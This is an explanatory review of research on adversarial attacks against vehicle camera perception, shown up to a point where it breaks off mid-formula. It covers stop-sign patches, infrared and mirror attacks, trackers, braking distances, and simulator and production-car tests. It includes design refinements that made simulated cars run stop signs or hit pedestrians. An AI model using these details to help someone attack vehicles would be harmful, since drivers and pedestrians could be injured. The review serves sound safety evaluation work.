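# Do adversarial image perturbations matter for real vehicles? From a fooled camera to a crash

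## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what lies between a camera image and the brakes?

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, meant to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. For a road vehicle, the input is usually the picture from a forward-facing camera, and the change may be a faint pattern spread over the pixels or a few stickers on a road sign. Software in the vehicle uses these pictures to find lanes, signs, other cars and pedestrians, and in many vehicles its output can lead to steering or braking. Such attacks are older than the neural networks that vehicles now use for this task. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, and dates the first effective method against neural networks to 2013.

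Several steps lie between a wrong label on one image and a crash. Most of the disagreement about whether these attacks matter for real vehicles is about those steps.

### The formula, and the access it assumes

A digital colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each running from 0 to 255. Call the image x, its correct label y, and the model f. The attacker looks for a change d such that

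f(x + d) ≠ y, with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The limit ε caps how much any single value in the image may change. It is called an ℓ∞ limit because it restricts the size of the largest change, regardless of how many values change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of models that resist such attacks, sets ε at 8/255 for the tiny CIFAR images and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet photographs. With a limit of 8/255, a mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136, a change of about 3% of the full range either way. A person would probably see nothing wrong. But every value can change at once, each in the direction that most increases the model's error, and the small changes add up. *Auto-ART* (2026) still gives 8/255 as the standard limit for CIFAR-10.

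To find d, an attacker usually searches for the permitted change that most increases the model's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made that search the inner part of a two-part problem, in which the outer part is training the model to keep its loss low even under the worst permitted change. Robust accuracy is the share of images on which no permitted change can make the model fail. Nobody can compute it exactly for a model of useful size, so testers run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of images the model still gets right, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

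The formula adds d to numbers already inside a computer. Kurakin and Goodfellow (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that all previous work had assumed the attacker could feed data straight into the model. That assumption suits a picture uploaded to a website, but in a car the numbers travel from the vehicle's own sensor to its own processor. Anyone able to rewrite them frame by frame has already broken into the electronics and presumably has simpler ways to cause a crash.

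So for vehicles, pixel-level perturbations serve mainly to measure a model's robustness, and researchers disagree about how good a measure they are. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly argues that a model that fails on small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, while a model that passes may still fail against them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues were more critical in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They looked for a real system whose attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found none. Their main example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to miss it can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model.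 Wind knocks signs down too, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They acknowledge that subtlety can help, because an attack that nobody notices stays up longer and is easier to deny. An attacker might therefore prefer a discreet sticker to a bag, but would still not need to keep pixel changes within 8/255.

### Attacks that pass through the lens

Kurakin and Goodfellow fed adversarial images to a model through a phone camera instead of altering its input pixels directly, and found that it still misclassified a large fraction of them. A year later, *Adversarial Patch* (2017) also removed the requirement that the perturbation be faint. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern placed in the scene. It can use any colours, so ε has no role, but the attacker has to keep its area small. Attacks on road signs usually use stickers on the sign or a poster that covers it, both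 plainly visible. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, also describe attacks that use light. In one, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a model then classified as 80 km/h. An attacker who can reach the camera can instead put a sticker on it, which alters the image without changing the scene. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), this produced the wrong label the attacker wanted 52% of the time on average.

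Physical attacks are harder to design than pixel-level ones. The attacker controls the printed pattern, but how it appears in the image also depends on distance, angle, weather and the camera. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a pattern 100 pixels wide at 10 metres is only 25 pixels wide at 40 metres. Designers therefore optimise a pattern over many simulated views at once. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) reported success rates of up to 92.4% against two well-known detectors of the time, at distances from 1 to 25 metres and angles up to 60 degrees either side. Those rates are for detectors that were not connected to a vehicle.

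The same paper used two terms that are still in use. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object or sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that is not there. Hiding a stop sign may lead a car to drive through a junction without stopping, and making a false one appear may lead it to brake in moving traffic.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate which change does the most damage. NIST describes this as a test against the worst case. Car makers do not publish their models, so an outsider will more likely try a transfer attack, designing the pattern on an available model and hoping it also works on the car's model. This sometimes works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between categories. A white-box success rate is therefore a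 poor predictor of what an outsider could do to a given car.

### From detection to the brakes

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle sensing, divides a self-driving system into perception, planning and control. Each stage relies on the output of the one before. Perception has several steps, and a camera error has to get through all of them.

First, a detector takes each frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Most published attack results cover only this step and report a per-frame success rate, which is the share of frames in which the attack makes the model err.

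Next, a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) describe the usual rule in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving*. The tracker opens a record for an object after H consecutive detections and deletes it after R consecutive misses. They took values of H and R of 4 and 6 from Baidu's Apollo driving software, 3 and 5 from Autoware, another open system, and 4 and 40 from a research paper. At 20 frames a second, a car going 35 mph covers about 5 metres during six misses (0.3 seconds) and about 31 metres during forty (two seconds).

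The choice of R strongly affects whether a hiding attack works. Suppose a patch hides a sign in 90% of frames and each frame is independent. The chance that the detector misses the sign in six given consecutive frames is 0.9⁶, or 53%. For forty frames, it is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. In reality, frames are far from independent because neighbouring ones look nearly alike, so misses cluster and the attacker does better than this calculation suggests. Even so, the same per-frame rate can lead to very different outcomes for the car.

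Some frames also matter more than others. Wang and colleagues put the minimum braking distance at about 15 metres for 30 mph and 20 metres for 35 mph. Once the car is closer than that, it can't stop at the line, so missing the sign changes little. Far away, the detector may miss even an unaltered sign. The frames in between matter most, and an average over the whole approach can hide a failure there.

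Many vehicles then combine the camera with other sensors, which is called sensor fusion. Radar measures distance and closing speed well but gives a coarse outline, while lidar, which scans with laser pulses, gives precise shape. Early fusion merges the raw data before any detector runs. Late fusion matches detections made separately from each sensor's data, for instance by checking whether a lidar box and a camera box overlap enough. The effect of fooling one sensor depends on how the designers handle disagreement: it can prevent braking if both sensors must report an obstacle, or cause braking if one report is enough. Some vehicles also have an independent channel, a sensor with its own path to the brakes that bypasses the camera's output. None of this helps much with reading a sign, because neither radar nor a lidar outline shows its wording.

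Planning turns the list of objects into a path and a speed, and control turns those into steering, throttle and brake commands. The vehicle then moves, which changes the next camera image. Engineers call this a closed loop, and it can either compound errors or correct them. A small steering error can put the car where the next image is harder to interpret, while a few more metres of approach can make a doubtful sign large and clear. *AD²* (2026) stresses that errors can cascade, particularly in end-to-end systems, which train perception and planning jointly. It notes that very few studies have tested such systems under attack in a closed loop.

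Not every car connects its camera to its brakes in this way. Traffic sign recognition reads signs and either shows them to the driver or adjusts the car's speed. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes without the driver when the car is about to hit something, so a missed stop sign does not trigger it. A car can use one camera for both functions and still have no path by which an altered sign would apply the brakes.

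The driver's role also varies. The industry's scale of automation runs from level 0, with none, to level 5, where no human is needed anywhere. Most systems that steer and control speed in cars on sale are level 2, which means the driver must watch the road and take over when the system errs. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has to rely on its own backup systems. A driver in a level 2 car may therefore correct for a misread sign with one press of the pedal, while the same error may go uncorrected in a robotaxi.

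### A wrong label, a wrong manoeuvre, an injury

The effect of an adversarial perturbation can be measured by the model's errors, as in an attack paper, by the vehicle's misbehavior, or by injuries to people. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) set out to connect the three in *The missing link*. They quote two sample claims from an earlier template for arguing that a self-driving car is safe: that the car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template has no step connecting the detector's accuracy to the crash rate.

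Their own method starts from patterns of errors over time, such as missing vehicles within 20 metres in at least 30% of the moments of a drive. Each pattern is dangerous only in certain situations. Failing to see an oncoming car matters much more when the vehicle is waiting to turn across its path than when the vehicle is parked. They bound the risk by multiplying rates for the pattern, the situation and the resulting crash. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, add that some hazards a vehicle misses resolve themselves, for instance when the car ahead speeds up again, and that a vehicle may detect others late but still in time. A vehicle can also detect a hazard and still crash, as when another car cuts in too close.

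For a hiding attack on a stop sign, the same reasoning gives a chain of five conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(E) × P(L | E) × P(U | E, L) × P(N | E, L, U) × P(H | E, L, U, N)

The bar means "given that", so each factor applies only to cases where everything before it has gone wrong. The table uses invented numbers for one pass of a driver-supervised car that normally stops at stop signs by itself.

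| Event | What has to happen | Invented probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | The model errs in the frames that matter | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L | The tracker or sign memory loses the sign | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| U | No other source, such as a map, corrects the error | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| N | Neither the driver nor a backup intervenes | 0.1 | 0.0075 |
| H | Someone is in the way and gets hurt | 0.02 | 0.00015 |

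On these figures, the attack fools the model in half of all passes, the car runs the sign in 7.5 passes per thousand, and someone is hurt in 1.5 per ten thousand. If there is no driver and a backup system catches only half of the remaining errors, N rises to 0.5 and the injury rate rises fivefold. The total risk also depends on how many cars pass the sign. If a thousand cars with drivers pass before anyone cleans it, the expected number of passes that end in injury is 0.15, which no road authority would consider negligible.

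Car makers already grade hazards similarly, by how often the situation arises, how bad the injury would be, and how well the people involved could avert it. *SAFARI* (2026), a test of how well language models do this grading, shows how much one factor can change the grade. In one scenario, a car is slowing at 40 km/h with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. Experts judged the situation easy to control and gave it a B on a scale where D requires the strictest safety measures. The model's ratings for frequency and severity matched the experts', but it did not account for the room left to react and gave a D.

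The chain is exact as long as each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. People go wrong when they fill it with rates from separate studies and treat the failures as independent. Low sun, for example, can blind both the camera and the driver. If the driver's 0.1 is an average over all weathers, but the attack works mostly in glare, when the true figure is 0.4, the invented example understates the harm by a factor of four. Dependence can also reduce the harm. Drivers brake more readily when they can see somebody crossing, so the passes in which nobody brakes will more often be at empty junctions, and H will be lower than a simple traffic count would suggest.

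## Does an altered stop sign make a moving car run it?

Most research on physical attacks against vehicles uses stop signs, because the consequence of missing one is easy to see. Researchers disagreed from the start about whether an altered sign would fool the detector in a car driving towards it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that it would not, because each pattern fools a detector only from a narrow range of distances and an approaching car's camera captures the sign at many.

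### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

Lu and colleagues photographed real stop signs from a car and altered 100 of the pictures to defeat YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in an image in a single pass. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign. At 0.5 metres, the most effective of their three methods cut YOLO's detection rate from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, the effect almost disappeared, with YOLO detecting 28% of the ordinary prints and 27% of the altered ones. They wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless somebody could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

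Tests at two distances are weak evidence for that conclusion. At 1.5 metres, YOLO missed nearly three-quarters of the ordinary prints, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. One pattern, coarser than the others, also worked better from farther away. It cut YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Distance blurs fine detail first, so a coarse pattern may survive at distances where a fine one fades.

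A group that included Ivan Evtimov and Kevin Eykholt put posters and stickers on stop signs and made a sign classifier misread them in video from a moving car. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that group's images and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

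Lu and colleagues' explanation was that a classifier and a detector do different jobs. The classifier in the earlier work received a close crop of the sign, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of distance and angle, so the pattern did not have to work across those changes. A detector must first find the sign in the whole scene, and it places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly. Lu and colleagues left open the possibility of fooling a detector, but said that nobody had shown it.

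Two months later, three of the same four people built patterns, some of them printed, that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although the changes to the sign had to be large (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then addressed the original objection by optimising each pattern over many simulated views in which the sign's size, position and perspective varied. They also changed what the attack minimised. YOLO v2 divides the picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes in each, and a sign goes undetected only if all 1,805 boxes fall below the detection threshold, so they minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any box.

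In a laboratory, YOLO v2 missed the altered signs in about 85% of video frames. Outdoors it missed them in 72.5% of frames when a poster covered the sign and in 63.5% when the attack used stickers. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, a detector that was not used to design the attack, in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors.

Eykholt and colleagues showed that one pattern can work over a range of distances up to 30 feet (about 9 metres), but they left moving vehicles to future work. Whether 9 metres is far enough depends on how far from the sign a car has to start braking.

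### Where the car has to see the sign

A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers

d = v² / 2a.

At 30 mph (v = 13.4 m/s), a car braking hard at 6 m/s² stops in 13.4² / 12, or about 15 metres. With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², it needs 26 metres. Wang and colleagues used these rates as a car's maximum and safe deceleration. The table also shows how far the car moves between frames at 20 frames per second.

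| Speed | Stopping distance, hard braking (6.0 m/s²) | Stopping distance, gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) | Distance per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10.4 m | 18.4 m | 0.56 m |
| 30 mph | 15.0 m | 26.4 m | 0.67 m |
| 35 mph | 20.4 m | 36.0 m | 0.78 m |

These are minimum figures, because the formula leaves out the time between seeing the sign and applying the brakes. Half a second of delay adds almost 7 metres at 30 mph.

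An attack therefore has to work before the car reaches its braking point, the last place from which it can still stop at the line. At 25 mph and above, the car passes that point before it enters the 9 metres that Eykholt and colleagues filmed. Their results are more relevant to a car travelling at 15 mph, which can stop within 4 to 7 metres.

The same stretch also weakens the first argument of Lu and colleagues. A pattern that works only over a small range of distances is enough for an attacker, provided that range is in the right place.

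### Newer signs, older measurements

Several newer studies have tested printed or projected patterns with real cameras, but most still report only how the detector or classifier performed, without connecting it to a vehicle's brakes. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), patterns confined to the edge of a sign fooled a known classifier in close to 80% of physical tests. The signs were again A4 prints, much smaller than real ones.

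In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to a working vehicle, a small research car with its own camera and an onboard computer running YOLOv5. They trained the detector on images matched to that camera. Their patches were images of animals, made by a generative model so that they would look less like noise. The car and the sign were both stationary during the tests. The researchers placed the sign at five distances from 0.3 to 0.9 metres, ran the detector for 15 seconds at each, and recorded its confidence score for a stop sign.

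At 0.3 metres, the large patches lowered the average confidence from 0.78 to between 0.42 and 0.46. At 0.9 metres, they lowered it by about 0.01. D'Urso and colleagues also tested plain white and black squares of the same sizes, a control that many attack papers lack. At the closest distance, the plain squares lowered confidence by 0.27 and 0.23, which is most of the drop caused by the optimised patches. At 0.6 metres, the large black square lowered confidence more than all three patches did. Part of the effect therefore came from covering the sign, which any sticker would do. The average confidence never fell below 0.40, so a detector with a cut-off of 0.3, a common setting, would probably still have detected the sign in most frames.

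An infrared attack did far better. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues showed that a pattern of infrared light on a sign can mislead a camera while people see nothing unusual. The attack works only on cameras without an infrared filter, but the researchers say many car cameras lack one because a filter makes them worse in the dark. They mounted a camera at rear-view mirror height and drove towards the sign from 30 metres away. At 30 km/h, the classifier classified a stop sign as a speed limit in 84.5% of frames, and in a separate test the detector missed the sign in 85.7%.

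Those two numbers are averages over the whole approach. A car at 30 km/h takes 3.6 seconds to cover 30 metres, or 72 frames at 20 frames per second. If the detector misses the sign in 86% of them, it still finds it in about ten. The tracker may never register the sign if those ten frames are scattered, but the car will stop if they come close together while it still has room. Zimmer and colleagues didn't connect the detector to a tracker or brakes, so we can't tell from their averages which would happen.

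Daylight also limits the attack. The outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux, roughly an overcast day, while full daylight is well above 10,000 lux. In digital simulations, a classifier trained on German signs mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign 76% of the time in near darkness, but only about 1% of the time at 5,000 lux. Attacks that hid the sign were less affected by light, succeeding 85% of the time against one detector and 56% against another.

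### From filmed signs to a simulated car

In the 2023 study whose tracker settings appeared earlier, Wang and colleagues chose the most effective stop-sign attack published so far for each of four detectors. They printed the signs at full size and stood them at the roadside, where cars would pass them. Then they filmed the signs along the lane over the distances that matter, from 45 metres down to 4. They divided the approach into nine distance bands and calculated how often the detector found the sign in each, using at least 400 frames per band.

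None of the original teams could supply code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt two of the attacks and used another team's own images for the third. The rebuilt attacks seem faithful to the originals. Their version of the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues fooled the detector in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet, compared with 63.5% in the original.

They put these rates into a driving simulator. The simulated car had an object tracker, the lane-following planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The simulator provides the sign's exact position, so the researchers started from perfect detections and randomly deleted some. If the detector had missed the sign in 60% of the filmed frames at a given distance, they deleted 60% of the simulated detections at that distance. The car approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and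 35 mph, from different starting positions, and the researchers counted a run as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

The car never ran the stop sign. The attacks had average success rates of 71.2%, 53.3%, 53.1%, 41.0% and 5.2%, but the tracker registered the sign before the braking point in every run.

The miss rates in each band explain why. The table gives the share of frames in which each of two detectors missed the sign. The attack on YOLO v2 is by Eykholt and colleagues, and the attack on YOLO v5 is a later design. "Redesigned" refers to the improved versions that Wang and colleagues later made.

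| Distance | v2, ordinary sign | v2, original attack | v2, redesigned | v5, ordinary sign | v5, original attack | v5, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 42% | 36% | 0% | 9% | 17% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10% | 66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 29% | 24% | 88% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 15–20 m | 69% | 65% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% | 93% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11% | 52% | 100% |
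| 30–35 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48% | 96% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–45 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 66% | 71% | 88% | 26% | 41% | 62% |

The 71.2% success rate, the highest of the attacks tested, greatly overstates the attack's effect. YOLO v2 detected no stop signs beyond 20 metres, altered or not, yet the score counts all five of those distance bands as complete successes. An ordinary sign would score 66% by the same measure. Between 10 and 20 metres, where an effect would matter, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

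The attack on YOLO v5 had a real effect, but too far from the sign to matter much. A car travelling at 35 mph that can brake hard has to start braking about 20 metres from the sign. It covers the 10 metres before that point in roughly twelve frames. The detector finds the altered sign 48% of the time in the first six frames and 88% of the time in the next six. Apollo's tracker needs four detections in a row to register an object. If the frames are independent, as they are in this simulation, the chance of at least one such run in the twelve frames is about 83%. Once the tracker has registered the sign, it deletes it only after six misses in a row. At a miss rate of 12%, the chance of six in a row is about three in a million.

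That calculation predicts one or two violations in ten runs. Wang and colleagues saw none with these settings, which could happen by chance.

### Aiming at the right stretch of road

Wang and colleagues then found two design faults that explained why earlier teams' attacks were weak at the distances that determine whether a car stops.

First, earlier designers had optimised their patterns over a uniform range of sign sizes, but a moving camera records far more frames of the sign at small sizes than at large ones. At constant speed the frames are evenly spaced along the road, while the sign's width in the image, s, is inversely proportional to distance, so the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². For a sign that is 100 pixels wide at 10 metres and 25 at 40, an optimiser that samples evenly between those sizes takes two-thirds of its samples from the last 10 metres of the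 approach (from 20 metres to 10), where the car spends only a third of its time.

The other fault was the range itself, which designers had picked without considering braking. A wide range weakens the attack because one pattern has to work for every sign size in it. Wang and colleagues showed this in a purely simulated test by designing the same attack twice. The version for a narrow range of small sizes hid the sign in 68% of frames at 10 to 15 metres and 81% at 15 to 20 metres, while the version for a wide range hid it in 0% and 1%. They therefore restricted the design to distances between the braking point and the farthest point at which the detector can recognise an ordinary sign.

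With both changes, the attack's average success rate on YOLO v5 rose from 41% to 62%, and violations at 35 mph rose from none in ten runs to all ten. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average across the detectors and speeds tested. Sampling the sizes correctly raised it by only about 20 points when tested alone, and restricting the range raised it by about 28.

In the tracker calculation, the redesigned pattern leaves detection rates of 0.3% and 6.6% over the same twelve frames. The chance of four detections in a row is then below one in ten thousand, so the tracker almost never registers the sign. The number of misses it tolerates then makes no difference, because there is no record to delete. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with a tracker that keeps an object through forty misses, against which the redesigned attack also caused violations in all ten runs.

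Slower cars were harder to fool. At 25 mph, the braking point is about 10 metres from the sign, where the sign looks large. The redesigned pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres and caused no violations. A smoother version hid it in 42% of frames at that range, but success between 20 and 25 metres fell from 93% to 24%, and the car still ran the sign in only one of ten attempts.

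### How solid is the zero?

People usually cite this study for the result that the published attacks never made the car run the sign. That is true of the main experiment, but the result is narrower than it sounds.

Ten runs per speed is a small sample. An attack that caused violations 26% of the time would still have a 5% chance of causing none in ten runs. Zero violations across three speeds is stronger evidence, but it cannot exclude a rate of several per cent, which would matter a great deal at a busy junction. The comparison between original and redesigned attacks covers only six of the nine combinations of detector and speed, because Wang and colleagues kept only those in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. The dropped combinations include YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph, as one would expect, since it detects nothing beyond 20 metres.

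The zero violation rate also depends on hard braking. In a separate test at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues varied the braking rate and the tracker settings. At 6 m/s², the original attack on YOLO v5 again caused no violations. At 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The reported overall average of 18% implies 40% for the forty-miss tracker. With ten runs per setting, the differences among the three rates at 3.4 m/s² could easily be chance. Together, though, they show that an attack that causes no violations on one car may cause them on a car that brakes more gently.

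It is less clear how much of this the attack caused. A car braking at 3.4 m/s² from 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop, and at that distance YOLO v5 misses an ordinary sign in about three-quarters of frames, so some of the gentle-braking runs might have failed without any attack. Wang and colleagues give no violation rate for an ordinary sign under gentle braking.

Pedestrians are a bigger exception. The researchers tested an older attack, a T-shirt pattern meant to hide its wearer from a detector, in the same way. Even without a redesign, the shirt led the simulated car to hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for two detectors at 25 mph to 100% for YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph. The redesigned shirt raised the average to 82%. So the claim that earlier attacks had no effect on the whole car holds for stop signs under the standard settings, but not for hiding attacks in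 general. There is again no comparison with a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. The simulated car also relied only on its camera, whereas many real cars have radar and an emergency braking system that might detect a pedestrian the camera missed.

The detectors were YOLO v2, v3 and v5 and Faster R-CNN, all public models from 2015 to 2020 that the attacker could inspect. Faster R-CNN was the most reliable and found the altered sign in every frame up to 40 metres, though Wang and colleagues suspect that the pattern suited a different version of the model.

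The weakest part of the simulation is that it deletes detections at random, whereas on a real road both misses and detections cluster. Clustered misses help an attacker make the tracker drop a sign it has already registered, but clustered detections make it harder to keep the tracker from registering the sign at all. If a detector finds the sign in only 7% of frames, randomly scattered hits will almost never produce four in a row, but a brief stretch of good light might. The simulation could therefore overstate or understate the attack's effect, and finding out which would require running the detector on the sign throughout the drive.

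### Closed-loop tests since 2025

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did that in simulation in *AdROD*. Their paper is mainly about a defence, but they first tested the attack without one. They put a patch designed with Wang and colleagues' method on a stop sign in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and ran the detector on the simulator's images 20 times a second. The car approached at 20 to 40 km/h (about 12 to 25 mph) and started to brake once the detector had found the sign in three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive.

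The car stopped safely for an ordinary sign at every speed. With the patch, it missed more stops as the speed rose. Wu and colleagues also tested weaker patches, with their brightness adjusted towards that of the surroundings. At 40 km/h, a patch adjusted 60% of the way still made the undefended car miss over half its stops, and a fully adjusted one made it miss more than 10%. Running the detector less often had little effect compared with speed. These results confirm the main finding about redesigned attacks in a different simulator, with a different stopping rule and without random deletions.

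Wu and colleagues' outdoor test is harder to reconcile with their simulation. They printed a patch made by the same method and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, because the camera could not resolve enough of the pattern. It then hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all of them between 8 and 4. Earlier attacks also worked close up and failed further away. At 40 km/h a car takes 0.7 seconds to get from 20 metres to 12, which gives the detector about 14 frames with a clear view of the sign. The simulated car needed only three to start braking, so by that rule it would have braked before the printed patch had any effect, and hard braking from 40 km/h takes only about 10 metres. The simulated patch seems to have worked from further away than the printed one. Another team recorded a car driving at 20 km/h towards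 patches that Wu and colleagues had re-optimised for its wide-angle camera. The patches hid the sign in 72% to 76% of frames, but nobody connected that recording to a car's brakes either.

An attack can also succeed by only delaying detection. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) drove a simulated car in CARLA towards a stop sign at 85 km/h. The car braked at a constant rate once its detection confidence was high enough. It stopped about 4 metres before an ordinary sign and about 10 metres beyond an altered one. If it braked at the same rate both times, it must have started braking 14.6 metres later for the altered sign, a distance it covers in about 0.6 seconds at that speed.

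Romano Martinez and colleagues then changed the braking program but not the detector. The new program estimated the distance to the sign from its height in the image, then calculated the deceleration needed to stop, v²/2d. The car stopped 7 metres short of the same altered sign. The detector presumably recognised the sign as late as before, but the car had enough spare braking power to stop in time. They report only one stopping position for each case, and 85 km/h is an unusual speed for approaching a stop sign, so the distances are illustrative at best. The test does show that whether a late detection leads to a violation can depend on the planner.

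False signs have also worked better when their design accounted for the driving setup. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simulated car stopped in every trial for a new kind of false stop sign and in none for the older designs. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used patches meant to stop a simulated car. One driving program stopped in all three repetitions when the patch design accounted for the simulator's lighting, and in none when it did not. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), in which pedestrians' clothing imitates a stop sign, counts an attack as successful only if it brings the car to a complete stop, and scores detections of the false sign separately.

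Tests on physical vehicles are rarer. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' result as a central reason for testing on hardware in a closed loop. *RACF* (2026) reports such a test for stop signs, with ten trials per setting and two stops in each. Software laid a patch over the sign in the camera image for between half a second and three seconds, timed to when the car needed to brake, and only after the detector had a stable view of the sign. A printed patch can't be timed this way, so the test examined what happens when a car loses a sign it has already found. Success depended most on how much of the sign the patch covered, and a patch that has to cover most of a sign gives an attacker no real advantage over simply covering the sign.

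## Do altered signs fool the cars people buy?

The tests so far used public detectors or ones the researchers had trained themselves. Traffic sign recognition in a car on sale is a closed product, so an attacker has to rely on transfer. The only output outsiders can usually see is an icon on the dashboard.

Ningfei Wang, who led the 2023 simulator study, also led the largest test of whether the published attacks work on such cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues drove four production cars towards altered signs and watched the dashboard.

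### Four cars and thirty combinations

The cars were 2023 or 2024 models from leading US brands. To protect the makers, the researchers published a list of five models, only four of which they had tested. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, and tested only hiding attacks. They chose the three published attacks that had already hidden a physical sign from a model the attacker could not inspect. These came from Eykholt and colleagues, *Seeing isn't Believing*, and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers designed the patterns using YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN as stand-ins for the cars' unknown models.

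This gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version, and each got three runs at 5 mph. An attack counted as successful if the car didn't display the correct sign.

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, both by keeping a stop sign off the same car's display. The other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was about 7% (six of 90 runs), but that average doesn't describe any of the cars well. The two successful patterns made one car easier to fool than many research models, while nothing hid any sign from the other three. The attack by Jia and colleagues, which they had reported as successful on a production car, failed on all four.

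Three runs per combination give only a rough estimate of how often an attack works. An attack that works 63% of the time has a 5% chance of failing all three runs, and one that works 37% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all three. The 28 zeros together are stronger evidence than any one alone. They make it very unlikely that these attacks work on most cars most of the time, but an attack could still work occasionally on a particular model.

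### Sign memory

Wang and colleagues investigated why production cars resisted attacks that had fooled research models. They showed each car a sign for one second, then hid it. After 60 seconds, three of the four cars still had it in memory. These cars store a sign's type and position until they have finished reacting to it.

In the simulator study, the tracker that kept signs longest dropped them after two seconds of missed detections. These cars kept a sign for at least sixty seconds, and possibly longer, since no one tested beyond that. A hiding attack can therefore fail if the car detects the sign once, anywhere on the approach, even if the pattern hides it from then on.

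Per-frame success rates don't account for the car storing signs it has already detected. Suppose a pattern has no effect during the first half of the approach and works in every frame of the second half, so its average success rate is 50%. A hiding attack with this pattern fails every time because the car has stored the real sign by halfway, while an appearing attack succeeds every time because the car stores the false sign in the second half.

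Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas. Let t be the shortest time in which the car can detect a sign and store it. At speed v the car covers a distance vt in that time, so an approach of length d contains

m = d / (vt)

segments, each of which gives the car one opportunity to store the sign. Let x be the chance that the attack succeeds in any one segment, and treat the segments as independent. A hiding attack has to succeed in all m of them:

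P(hiding works) = x × x × … × x = xᵐ.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, which has probability (1 − x)ᵐ:

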